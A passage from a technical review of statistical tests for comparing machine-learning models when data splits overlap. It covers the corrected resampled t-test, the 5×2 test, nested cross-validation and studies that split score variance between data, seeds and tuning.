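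The amount of data relative to network size changes too. ViT-Base has 85.8 million weights, and UC Merced provides about 1,500 training images. Variance does not always fall steadily as data is added. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian neural networks that redraws the training sample as well as the initial weights, describes spikes in variance at particular training-set sizes. If the position of a spike depends on network size, a comparison at one amount of data could measure one network at its spike and the other away from its own.

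Finally, a few failed runs can dominate a standard deviation, as may have happened with the tiny Transformer in Akan. Such failures are easy to miss in a small study. If a model fails in 20% of runs, there is about an 11% chance that ten runs will include no failures.

### A fair test of size

A fair test would use one architecture and change only its width or only its depth. Every size would get the same tuning effort, either through its own search for the learning rate and warm-up or through a method such as μP that transfers them between sizes. Training would end by a common rule, such as when the validation score stops improving, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. All sizes would use the same training examples and the same test items, and the comparison would be repeated with several amounts of data.

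The analyst would then subtract the test-set noise expected from each network's errors, and report the number of failed runs separately from the spread of scores among the remaining runs. Dufour and colleagues meet several of these conditions, but they vary only seeds. To separate luck in training from luck in the data, the analyst would need to run several seeds on each of several splits, using the same splits for every network size. The variation among seeds within a split would then measure luck in training, and the variation among the split averages, after allowing for the seed noise left in them, would measure luck in the data.

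## Testing a difference between two models when the splits overlap

Researchers who have scored two models on the same splits usually want to know whether the average difference could be due to chance. Many use a paired t-test, which divides the average paired difference by its standard error and checks whether the ratio, t, is larger than chance would normally produce. In *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) studied how much the test's result depends on the way the data are split. They built pairs of classifiers designed so that neither had an advantage, and compared each pair by k-fold cross-validation, repeated up to ten times.

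They used three collections of brain scans. One task was to tell 222 people with Alzheimer's disease from 222 healthy people, and another was to tell 300 people with autism from 300 without it. In the third, called ABCD, the classifier had to identify the sex of 1,000 children aged nine or ten. For each comparison, Jafrasteh and colleagues did the following:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers centred on zero, one for each input feature.
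2. Train a logistic regression on the training folds.
3. Make one classifier by adding the vector to the trained coefficients, and another by subtracting it.
4. Score both on the test fold, and repeat for every fold and every repetition with the same vector.
5. Run a paired t-test on all the pairs of scores.

They ran 100 such comparisons for each combination of folds (from 2 to 50) and repetitions (from 1 to 10), and counted how often p fell below 0.05. On ABCD, this positive rate rose by an average of 0.49 from one repetition to ten, and by 0.07 from two folds to 50. The same tendency appeared on the other two datasets and when a small neural network replaced the logistic regression. On simulated data with 100,000 examples, the number of repetitions mattered less.

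The positive rate is not quite a false-alarm rate, because the two classifiers differ slightly in their accuracy on new people. Chance decides which classifier the random vector favours, but any particular vector favours one of them. If the vector points partly in the same direction as the trained coefficients, adding it makes them larger and subtracting it makes them smaller. The part of the vector perpendicular to the coefficients then tilts the decision boundary more in the subtracted version, making that version slightly less accurate. A good test with enough data could detect this difference. But ten repetitions use the same people as one, so they add little evidence about new people.

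### Why repetition makes the p-values smaller

The ordinary t-test estimates the standard error as the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. Ten repetitions of 50-fold cross-validation produce 500 differences, which the test treats as independent observations.

Suppose, to simplify, that a classifier's success on a person depends only on that person and not on who else was in the training part. Each repetition then gives the same average difference, because it tests the same people once each. With ten repetitions, the true standard error stays the same, but the test's estimate of it shrinks to about 31% of the true value. A difference of 0.61 true standard errors is then enough for significance. Two equally good classifiers would differ by at least that much 54% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% with one repetition to 54% with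 ten. That is about the rise seen on ABCD, although the simplification is too crude for the match to mean much.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich compared several tests by simulation in 1998 and concluded that nobody should use a t-test on repeated random splits because it produced so many false positives. A t-test on ten-fold cross-validation produced fewer, but still too many. Dietterich proposed the 5×2 test for researchers able to train each model ten times.

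It divides the dataset into two random halves, trains both models on one half, tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. This happens five times with new random halves, which gives ten paired differences. Let dᵢ and dᵢ′ be the two differences from repetition i. They come from separate test sets and separate training sets, so their disagreement gives a fair idea of how much a single difference varies. The variance estimate from repetition i is sᵢ² = (dᵢ − dᵢ′)²/2, and the test statistic is

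t = d₁ / √( (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5 ).

With five degrees of freedom, the result is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.57 or below −2.57. The numerator uses only one of the ten differences because the variance of a single difference is easier to estimate than the variance of an average of ten dependent differences.

This makes the result depend on the order of the repetitions. Suppose the five pairs of differences, in percentage points, are (1.2, 0.4), (1.0, 0.2), (1.6, 0.6), (0.3, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.1). The denominator is 0.60 points, so t = 1.2/0.60, or about 2.0, which is not significant. If the third repetition had come first, the same ten differences would have given t = 1.6/0.60, or about 2.7, which is significant.

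The 5×2 test also had the lowest power of the tests Nadeau and Bengio tried, meaning that it was the least likely to detect a real difference. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a collection of 20,000 images of letters, and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on each. Even tests that had to discard 40% of the data to make the comparison fair had more power. Nadeau and Bengio attribute the 5×2 test's low power to its numerator, which uses a single difference, while the other tests averaged fifteen.

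### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio kept the average over all K random splits and enlarged its standard error instead. Let v be the variance of one paired difference and ρ the between-split correlation, so that two differences have covariance ρv. By the variance formula for an average of dependent scores, the average of K differences has variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The sample variance S² of the K differences, like that of single scores, estimates only v(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by v(1 − ρ) gives the number by which S² should be multiplied:

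1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The ordinary t-test uses 1/K alone, which is right only if ρ is zero. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ equal to the test fraction. If the test part has n₂ examples and the training part n₁, then ρ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂) and ρ/(1 − ρ) = n₂/n₁. The corrected standard error is therefore

S × √(1/K + n₂/n₁).

The rest of the test is the same as before, with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

The derivation requires every pair of splits to have the same covariance. Afendras and Markatou (2015) proved in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* that this is true for both random splits and k-fold whenever the losses have a finite variance. But the value of ρ is an assumption. For a paired difference, the test fraction would equal ρ exactly if training on different examples never changed which emails model A gets right and model B gets wrong. This is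 less plausible than the corresponding assumption about one model's accuracy. Emails that are easy or hard for both models cancel out of the difference, and those that remain are often borderline cases, where a new training set is most likely to change the answer. The test fraction can then overestimate ρ, which makes the corrected test too cautious.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares two models on 20 random splits, each holding out 20% of the data for testing. Model A scores 0.010 higher on average, and the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.012.

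| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected resampled t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the sample variance | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/20 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.0027 | 0.0066 |
| t | 3.73 | 1.52 |
| Critical value, 19 degrees of freedom | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | 0.004 to 0.016 | −0.004 to 0.024 |

The ordinary test finds strong evidence for model A, with a p-value of about 0.001. The corrected test gives a p-value of about 0.15, and its confidence interval includes a small advantage for model B.

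More splits would not change the result of the corrected test if the average and the standard deviation stayed the same. The multiplier cannot fall below 0.25, so the corrected t cannot rise above 0.010/0.006, or 1.67, and the critical value is never below 1.96. The ordinary t grows without limit as splits are added, so with enough splits an ordinary t-test will give a significant result for any two models whose average difference over all possible splits of one dataset is not exactly zero.

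The test result in this example also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. With 20 splits, the difference is not significant at ρ = 0.20, but it would be if ρ were below about 0.10. A researcher with one dataset cannot reliably tell these two values apart.

In their simulations, Nadeau and Bengio set the significance level at 10%. The corrected test's false-alarm rate was close to 10% or slightly lower when 90% of the data was used for training, whereas the uncorrected test's rate was far above 10%.

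They also proposed the *conservative Z*, a test that doesn't assume a value for ρ. It divides the dataset into two random halves and runs repeated random splitting separately within each. The halves share no examples, so their two averages are independent, and half the squared gap between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance of such an average. Repeating this with other random halves and averaging the results makes the estimate more precise. The estimate is for a dataset half the size, where models have fewer training examples and probably vary more, so the test should be conservative. In the simulations it had about the same power as the corrected t-test, but needed five to ten times as many further rounds of training.

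### Correcting repeated k-fold cross-validation

Jafrasteh and colleagues also tried the corrected test on their pairs of classifiers. It gave higher p-values than the ordinary test, but the positive rate was still highest with many folds and repetitions. They concluded that the correction does not solve the underlying problem.

Part of the explanation may be that Nadeau and Bengio derived the multiplier for random splits, whose test parts overlap, while the folds of a single cross-validation do not. If we again assume that success on a person depends only on that person, we can work out how each test's standard error compares with the true one.

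| Cross-validation | Number of differences | Ordinary standard error ÷ true | Corrected standard error ÷ true | Critical value of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 folds, once | 2 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 12.71 |
| 50 folds, once | 50 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.01 |
| 2 folds, ten times | 20 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| 50 folds, ten times | 500 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 1.96 |

On this simplified account, the corrected test is much too cautious after one round of cross-validation and nearly right after ten. Its positive rate would therefore rise with repetition, even if that rate never exceeded the intended 5% for equal models. Two-fold cross-validation run once is a special case because a standard deviation of two numbers is so unreliable that t must exceed 12.71 for a significant result.

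The calculation leaves out how changing the training examples affects the models, so it cannot explain all the results. It does suggest using the correction with random splits or repeated k-fold, but not with a single round of k-fold.

### Why no formula works for all data

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula for estimating the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data.

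Their argument starts from the errors on the n individual examples. Let σ² be the variance of one error. Let ω be the covariance between two errors in the same test fold, which come from the same trained model, and γ the covariance between two errors in different folds, which come from models with overlapping training data. For 5,000 emails and five folds, the variance of the average error is

0.0002σ² + 0.1998ω + 0.8γ.

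Each weight is the fraction of all pairs of errors that are of that kind, including each error paired with itself, so the weights add up to 1.

Even a tiny covariance between folds can add substantially to the variance. With an error rate of 10%, σ² is 0.09 and the first term is 0.000018. A correlation of about 0.0001 between errors in different folds would make the last term 0.000008, which would add 44% to the variance.

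A researcher can try to estimate these quantities from the squared errors and the products of pairs of errors. If μ is the true mean error, the expected square is σ² + μ², the expected product within a fold is ω + μ², and the expected product between folds is γ + μ². The required weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum of these is the variance plus μ². Removing μ² requires an unbiased estimate of it, such as the product of two independent errors, but cross-validation never provides two independent errors because every model's training data overlap with the other data in some way. Subtracting the square of the observed average doesn't help, because its expected value is μ² plus the variance being estimated.

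The theorem does not rule out estimates that are deliberately too high, that work only for particular kinds of data, or that become accurate as datasets grow. Other researchers have proved, for instance, that pooling all n errors and treating them as independent gives valid intervals in large samples, provided that replacing one training example barely changes the model. These intervals are for the average error of the k models trained during cross-validation.

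That condition is harder to meet when two models are compared. He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, cite a proof by Bayle and colleagues that two learning procedures can each be stable enough while the comparison between them is not. This is probably because much of the ordinary noise cancels out of a paired difference between similar models, so the small effects of changing the training data account for more of the remaining variation.

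Dependence between folds can also change the shape of a statistic's distribution, and then even a perfect variance estimate gives the wrong p-value. He and Yan studied this in medical trials. A model trained on some folds ranks the patients in another fold by their predicted benefit from a treatment, and a test checks whether the patients ranked high benefited more. If the treatment helps everyone equally, the ranking is pure noise, and each fold's noise affects the rankings of the others.

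By their formula, the true variance for the simplest model, with one patient characteristic, is 41% above the usual estimate with two folds and 88% above it with ten. With two folds, the distribution has two peaks instead of one. In this setting, the variance corrections from the cross-validation literature were sometimes too large and sometimes too small. A benchmark comparison is less extreme because both models have normally learned something real, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing models that have barely learned anything.

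### Whether a rerun gives the same verdict

Two researchers with the same data, models and test can reach different conclusions because they drew different random splits. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, argued that this should rarely happen with a good test. They measured replicability as the chance that two runs of a test on the same data give the same result. If a test finds a significant difference in seven of ten runs, for example, 24 of the 45 pairs of runs match, so its replicability is 0.53.

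The 5×2 test did badly on this measure, which is unsurprising because its numerator comes from one random half of the data. Bouckaert and Frank recommended ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation with the corrected standard error.

Averaging over more splits makes a verdict more repeatable because it depends less on which splits were drawn. Suppose the differences in the worked example average exactly 0.010 over all possible splits, with a standard deviation of exactly 0.012. A new set of 20 splits, with its own estimate of the standard deviation, would give a significant result in the corrected test about 15% of the time, and two such sets would agree about 74% of the time. With 100 splits in each set, they would agree about 86% of the time. This agreement does not show whether the verdict is correct for new data. The ordinary t-test would be more repeatable here because it would nearly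 always find a significant difference.

Researchers can also choose the number of folds, the number of repetitions, and the test. Jafrasteh and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed and found studies using each number of folds from two to ten, and many using more than 20. To see how much these choices matter, they compared five common classifiers on their three datasets. For each pair of classifiers, they tried 25 combinations of folds and repetitions with four tests: the ordinary t-test, the corrected t-test, McNemar's test, and DeLong's test, which compares how well two classifiers rank positive cases above negative ones.

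On ABCD, every pair of classifiers differed significantly in at least one of the 100 analyses, but no pair did so in all of them. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an accuracy of 0.59, against 0.66 to 0.72 for the others, so some of its comparisons were significant in more than 80% of analyses with every test. In the Alzheimer's task, all five classifiers had accuracies between 0.78 and 0.80, but some differences were still significant in some analyses. Averaged over all pairs and datasets, the positive rate was 0.44 for McNemar's test, 0.37 for the ordinary t-test, 0.33 for the corrected t-test and 0.30 for DeLong's test.

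Someone who wants a significant result can therefore often find one by trying different setups, and readers won't notice if the paper reports only the setup that worked. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest that researchers who have only one dataset should consistently use McNemar's or DeLong's test, whose results depended less on the number of folds. They also suggest deciding in advance how large an improvement has to be to matter, such as five percentage points. But McNemar's test on pooled folds still treats the errors as independent, so its results are more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

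### Nested cross-validation

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani took another approach to the variance problem, after finding that ordinary cross-validation intervals could miss the true error far too often. Their method, *nested cross-validation*, measures how wrong cross-validation is by trying it on part of the data and checking the answer on the rest. (The same name is also used for a way of tuning models without looking at the test data.) With five folds, it works as follows:

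1. Hold out one fold, and run cross-validation on the other four to get an estimate of the error rate.
2. Train on all four folds, and measure the error rate on the held-out fold.
3. Square the gap between the two error rates, and subtract the part that comes from the limited size of the held-out fold.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results.

Suppose the inner cross-validation gives an error rate of 12%, and the model gets 15% of 200 held-out examples wrong. The squared gap is 0.0009. The held-out error rate has a variance of about 0.15 × 0.85/200, or 0.00064, and subtracting this leaves 0.00026 as an estimate of the squared error of cross-validation. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, so the method needs many repetitions. Bates and colleagues then adjust the average slightly for the full dataset size. They also keep the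 final standard error between the value for independent errors and √5 times that value. To compare two models, one can replace the single model's error on each example with the difference between the two models' errors.

### Thirteen interval methods compared

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested 13 ways of calculating a confidence interval for a model's error. They used 19 prediction problems with tabular data (ten classification, nine regression), datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples, and models ranging from linear regression to tuned neural networks. One problem came from a physics simulation with 11 million examples, and the researchers generated the data for the other 18 themselves. This gave them enough data to draw 500 separate datasets for most experiments and to use another 100,000 examples to find each model's true error almost exactly.

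A 95% interval should contain the true error in 95% of the datasets. The share of datasets in which it does is its *coverage*. A very wide interval can easily reach 95% coverage, so Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also rejected methods whose typical interval was more than about twice as wide as necessary. The table gives the main results for six methods.

| Method | Times each model is trained | Coverage and width |
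|---|---|---|
| Single split, 90% for training | 1 | Coverage about 91%, clearly wider intervals than the corrected t |
| k-fold with pooled errors | 5 or 10 | Narrow intervals, coverage somewhat too low, worst for decision trees |
| 5×2 | 10 | Close to 95% only from 5,000 examples, and much too low for random forests |
| Corrected resampled t, 90% for training | 25 | Coverage close to 95%, moderate width |
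| Nested cross-validation, 3 repetitions | 75 | Good for simple models, too low for tuned neural networks |
| Conservative Z | 105 | Marginally better coverage than the corrected t, wider intervals |

For datasets larger than about 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the corrected resampled t with at least 25 splits, or the conservative Z if more computation and wider intervals are acceptable. For smaller datasets, they recommend the conservative Z or nested cross-validation with at least 25 repetitions, which requires training each model at least 625 times. The corrected t and the conservative Z can in principle also be used for F1, but nested cross-validation needs a measure that is a plain average over examples.

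The corrected interval worked well only when 90% of the data went into training. With smaller training parts, the models had higher errors than a model trained on all the data, so the intervals were centred too high. The same problem explains the 5×2 method's poor results for random forests, which were still improving with more data. This conflicts with Afendras and Markatou's finding that a half-and-half split minimises the variance of the average for linear and logistic regression, but their criterion does not include the bias from training on less data. The bias matters less when comparing two models, provided that both lose about the same amount of accuracy.

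The study is a limited guide to comparing models because it tested intervals for the error of one model, not for the difference between two. The correlation between splits may be quite different for a difference. The 5×2 test performed poorly, but it was designed for comparisons, so this was not an entirely fair test of it. All the methods did so badly on three of the regression problems that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues analysed those problems separately. At least some of them had extreme outliers, and coverage improved considerably with an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. Even the best methods did worse when training or tuning involved a lot of randomness, which none of the thirteen formulas takes into account.

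### Comparisons across several datasets

These tests concern one dataset at a time. Showing that one learning procedure is generally better than another requires several datasets, but pooling all their splits in one t-test would treat 20 splits of one dataset like 20 different datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends reducing each dataset to one average score per procedure. If the datasets have separate sources, these averages are independent, and the overlap between splits no longer affects the test.

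An ordinary t-test on the averages would still have problems, because a one-point gain may be large on one dataset and trivial on another, and a single unusual dataset can dominate the result. To compare two procedures, A and B, Demšar prefers the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, and compares the sum of the ranks where A won with the sum where B won. If A wins on seven of eight datasets, p is 0.016 when its one loss is the smallest of the eight differences and 0.195 when it is the largest.

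For three or more procedures, Demšar recommends the *Friedman test*. It ranks the procedures within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, further tests identify which pairs of procedures differ. Running more splits makes the average score on each dataset more precise, but checking whether an advantage extends to other datasets requires testing on more of them.

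## How much of the variance comes from the split in five deep-learning tasks

The corrected t-test allows for shared data, but it doesn't separate the variation in scores due to the data from that due to seeds or tuning. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured this for five deep-learning tasks by changing one source of variation at a time. Resampling the data changed the scores more than any other source they tested. They used these results to work out how researchers with limited computing power should compare two models.

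### Five tasks, one source at a time

| Task | Model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: sort small photographs into ten classes | VGG11, a convolutional network | 60,000 |
| Pascal VOC: label each pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to | Segmentation network built on a pretrained ResNet-18 | 2,913 |
| SST-2: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive | BERT | about 68,000 |
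| RTE: decide whether one text follows from another | BERT | about 2,500 |
| MHC: predict how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune-system protein | Network with one hidden layer | – |

Bouthillier and colleagues varied the data with the bootstrap. For CIFAR-10, they pooled the 6,000 images of each class and drew 4,000 with replacement for training, then drew 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing from the images left over. Because some images are drawn more than once, a training set of 40,000 images has only about 29,000 different ones.

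They trained each model 200 times on different resamples of the data, with all other seeds fixed. They then did the same for initial weights, the order of the training examples, random distortions of the inputs, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), varying one source at a time. They also ran each model 200 times with nothing changed, to measure numerical noise from the hardware and software. The segmentation network never gave exactly repeatable results, even with all seeds fixed. BERT always started from the same pretrained weights, so its "initial weights" are only those of the small final layer that makes the prediction.

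For tuning, they compared random search, grid search, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting. They ran each search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per run, and kept the data and training seeds fixed. For the grid search, they shifted the ends of the grid slightly at random.

### The shares

Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data, and about as much as varying the order of the training examples. (Half the variance is still 71% of the standard deviation.) Tuning produced about as much variance as the initial weights, averaged over the three search methods. So the usual practice of retraining with different initial weights on a fixed split captures only one of the smaller sources. The variances from each source can't be added up to give the total because the sources interact.

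Some of the shares are more precise than others. If scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from 200 runs is accurate to within about 5%, but one estimated from 20 searches is accurate only to within about 16%. Each source was also varied while all the others were held fixed at one arbitrary choice, and a different choice could have given somewhat different shares. Longer searches would probably not have made tuning more consistent, since in most cases the spread between searches had stabilized before the fiftieth trial.

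Resampling changes both the training examples and the test items, but in the three classification tasks the match with the binomial formula suggests that the test items are the main cause of the variance. RTE has about 250 test pairs per resample. At an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 90%. Reducing RTE's standard deviation to half a point would take 8,400 test pairs, more than three times the number in the whole dataset.

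Test-item noise may also explain why initial weights contributed a little under half as much variance as the split. By Jordan's formula, test-item noise alone gives a variance over seeds of about the error rate divided by 2n, roughly half the binomial variance. Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points over seeds, and the binomial formula gives 0.23, so the ratio of the variances is 0.43. If this explanation is right, a larger test set would reduce the variance from both sources and leave their ratio much the same, until real differences between the trained networks became visible.

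### Compared with published improvements

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the total spread in scores with the improvements between successive records on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The average improvement was about 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score when everything varies.

The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. With one run of each model, a lead must therefore be at least 2.3σ to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which is more than the average improvement. With two runs of each model, the threshold drops to 1.6σ.

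These comparisons use a σ measured on one model per task, and more accurate models have less test-item noise. At 99% accuracy, the binomial standard deviation is about a third of its value at 90%. Some improvements near the top of a leaderboard may therefore be more reliable than a σ from an older model suggests.

### Tuning once or on every split

The most thorough way to estimate a procedure's average score is to draw a new resample, set new seeds and run a new tuning search for every score. Bouthillier and colleagues call this the ideal estimator. With k scores and T tuning trials per search, it takes about k × T trainings. A faster method tunes once and reuses the chosen settings for all k scores, which takes about k + T trainings. For 100 scores, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours and the faster method took 21.

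The version that takes less compute can vary only the initial weights, only the data, or everything except tuning. Varying more sources spreads out the individual scores but usually makes their average more precise. Any source that stays fixed affects all the runs in the same way, so averaging cannot remove its effect.

Suppose that resampling the data contributes 4 units of variance, seeds contribute 2 and tuning contributes 2, and that these add up. All the variances below are for one dataset.

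| What changes between runs | Visible variance of the scores | True variance of an average of 10 | True variance with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 2 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Data and seeds | 6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Data, seeds and tuning | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The scores in the first row look the most stable but give the worst estimate. All ten come from the same resample, so if it happens to be easy, they are all too high, and the error doesn't show up as variation between them.

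With up to 100 runs, varying only the initial weights never did better than about two runs of the ideal estimator. Varying only the data was as good as two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except tuning was as good as two to 100. This last method matched the ideal estimator only on the protein task, where tuning contributed relatively little variance.

Reusing one search also means that the settings are chosen partly on test data, because later resamples put some of the examples used for tuning into the test part. This breaks Eve and colleagues' condition that tuning must use only data from the training side of the split.

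Accidental overlap between tuning and test examples probably inflates scores only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose settings by their test scores. They used five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and RTE, with eight models per task. For each model they drew 30 bootstrap splits and tried 30 random settings on each, for 36,000 trainings in all. Tuning on the test part raised scores on every task, but the gain was often small compared with other noise, such as the choice of split. When they tuned all the models this way, the rankings hardly changed. Accidental overlap should have a smaller effect than tuning on the test part itself.

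### What the 1/k formula covers

According to Bouthillier and colleagues, the ideal estimator's variance is σ²/k, so its error approaches zero as k grows. This holds for their target, the average score over all resamplings of the given dataset. Given that dataset, the k scores are independent because each has its own resample, seeds and search.

This isn't true for performance on the population the dataset came from, because resampling and retuning reduce only the split noise. The sampling variance remains, and O'Connell and Speiser prove that it is the same for all splitting schemes with the same training fraction.

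In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) give a rare direct comparison between resampling and collecting new data. They fine-tuned an agent with 35 billion weights that operates websites from screenshots, and measured how often it took the right action on a screen where it had previously gone wrong. On their hardest task, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.36 when each run trained on a newly collected batch of data, and 0.18 when the runs used subsamples of a single batch. Three of the ten runs on new batches almost completely failed (a success rate below 0.10), compared with none of the 24 runs on subsamples, though the numbers of runs are small.

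### The share of splits that a model wins

Bouthillier and colleagues wanted a decision rule that would ignore differences too small to matter. They proposed the *probability of outperforming*, the probability that procedure A scores higher than procedure B when both run on the same random split. The rule works as follows:

1. Run A and B on k splits, with the same split and where possible the same seeds for both.
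2. Calculate the share of splits on which A scores higher.
3. Draw k of the pairs with replacement, recalculate the share, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of these shares is a bootstrap confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The first condition makes chance an unlikely explanation for A's lead, and the second allows for A winning at least three times in four. Here is an invented example with ten splits.

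| Split | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4 | 89.8 | A |
| 2 | 89.1 | 89.5 | B |
| 3 | 91.0 | 90.1 | A |
| 4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | A |
| 5 | 88.7 | 88.1 | A |
| 6 | 90.9 | 91.1 | B |
| 7 | 89.8 | 89.0 | A |
| 8 | 90.5 | 89.7 | A |
| 9 | 89.4 | 89.1 | A |
| 10 | 91.2 | 90.6 | A |

A wins eight of the ten splits and leads by 0.46 points on average. The bootstrap interval for its share of wins runs from 0.5 to 1.0, and because the lower end is not above 0.5, the result is inconclusive under the rule. With nine wins, the interval would have been 0.7 to 1.0 and A would have passed.

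The verdict can also change with the number of splits when the share of wins stays the same:

| Wins for A | Share | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.00 | No conclusion |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 | A is better |
| 20 of 29 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.86 | A is better |
| 345 of 500 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.73 | Difference too small to matter |

A share of 0.69 passes with 29 splits and fails with 500. The rule only requires the data to be consistent with A winning 75% of the time, which is easy when there are few splits. It doesn't require good evidence that A wins that often.

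### How many pairs the rule needs

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend at least 29 runs of each procedure. They chose this number, using a formula for the Mann-Whitney test, to keep both false positives and false negatives to 5% when A truly wins 75% of the time. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 181 runs by the same formula.

The Mann-Whitney test, however, compares every score of A with every score of B, while the rule counts only the matched pairs. With 29 independent pairs, A has to win at least 20. A procedure that truly wins 75% of the time would fall short of 20 in about 17% of experiments, not 5%. If the two procedures were equal, A would falsely win in about 3% of experiments.

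### Simulated error rates

To compare the rule with common practice, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated scores from normal distributions with the variances measured in the five tasks. A false positive means concluding that procedure A is better than procedure B when the two are equal, and a false negative means failing to conclude that A is better when it wins at least 75% of the time. Under the two simpler rules, A counted as better if it led by the average published improvement, 2σ.

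| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single run of each, lead above 2σ | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, lead above 2σ | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins in 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The share of wins kept reasonable error rates even with the cheap estimator that tunes only once, although the ideal estimator did better.

Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than a single run because of the 2σ threshold. If scores are normal and independent, an A that wins 75% of the time leads by only about 0.95σ. Noise sometimes pushes that lead above 2σ in a single comparison, but almost never in an average of 50. A would have to win 92% of the time for its true lead to reach 2σ. The average rule therefore requires a much larger improvement than the rule based on wins, and its 90% miss rate is not a reason to avoid averaging. Bouthillier and colleagues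 acknowledge that the threshold is the average rule's main problem and that a t-test would set the threshold from the variance.

The simulations also assume that scores are normally distributed. The measured scores were close to normal in four of the five tasks. The exception was SST-2, where the test set was so small that scores could take only a limited number of values. Coakley and Gundersen later found that scores over 100 seeds were often not normal, particularly in time-series forecasting.

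When one model occasionally fails badly, the share of wins and the average score can favour different models. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70–85% of single-split comparisons, but a few very poor runs pulled its average slightly below BERT's. A researcher who can retrain after a bad run might prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while one who can train only once might prefer BERT, so whether to compare models by wins or by average depends on how people will use the training procedure.

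Finally, the bootstrap interval treats the pairs as independent, as the ordinary t-test does. Suppose two procedures are equally good over the population, their paired differences are normal, and the between-split correlation is 0.2. With 50 splits of one dataset, the rule would declare A better about 23% of the time, compared with under 2% if the splits were independent, because a dataset that happens to suit A will suit it on most of the splits. With unlimited splits the rate would fall to about 9%, because few datasets would favour A strongly enough for it to win three-quarters of the splits. The 0.75 threshold therefore gives some protection against a dataset that happens to favour one procedure, but only when there are many splits.

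### Measurements on newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured some of the same sources of variance in other models. Unlike the 2021 study, none of those below varied the data, the seeds and the tuning separately.

Sahu and Pandey come closest for a large model. For each of three website tasks, they trained their agent on three separately collected batches of data, using the same eight seeds for each batch. The shares below are calculated from their published standard deviations.

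| Task | Batch of training data | Seed | Differences between test screens | Remaining run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping after placing an order | 16% | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Clicking the right form field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Clicking a search filter | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed matters little, but the "seed" column counts only a seed's consistent effect across batches. If a seed works well with one batch and badly with another, that variation goes into the last column. The 2021 design, which used one dataset and changed the seeds, would have counted both kinds as seed variance. Together they exceed the training data's share of the variance in the first two tasks and nearly equal it in the third. Three batches are also very few for estimating a variance, and the test screens stayed the same, whereas the 2021 bootstrap changed the test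 items too.

A much smaller experiment shows how much the choice of test items can affect scores. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a model predicts the next state in planning problems, with only five to ten problems per domain. Two of the three seeds happened to hold out the same problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. The third seed held out other problems, and its score was 11 points away, which is unsurprising with so few problems.

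In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, by contrast, the seed caused more variance than the benchmark's sampling error, so running several seeds on a fixed split would have captured the larger source.

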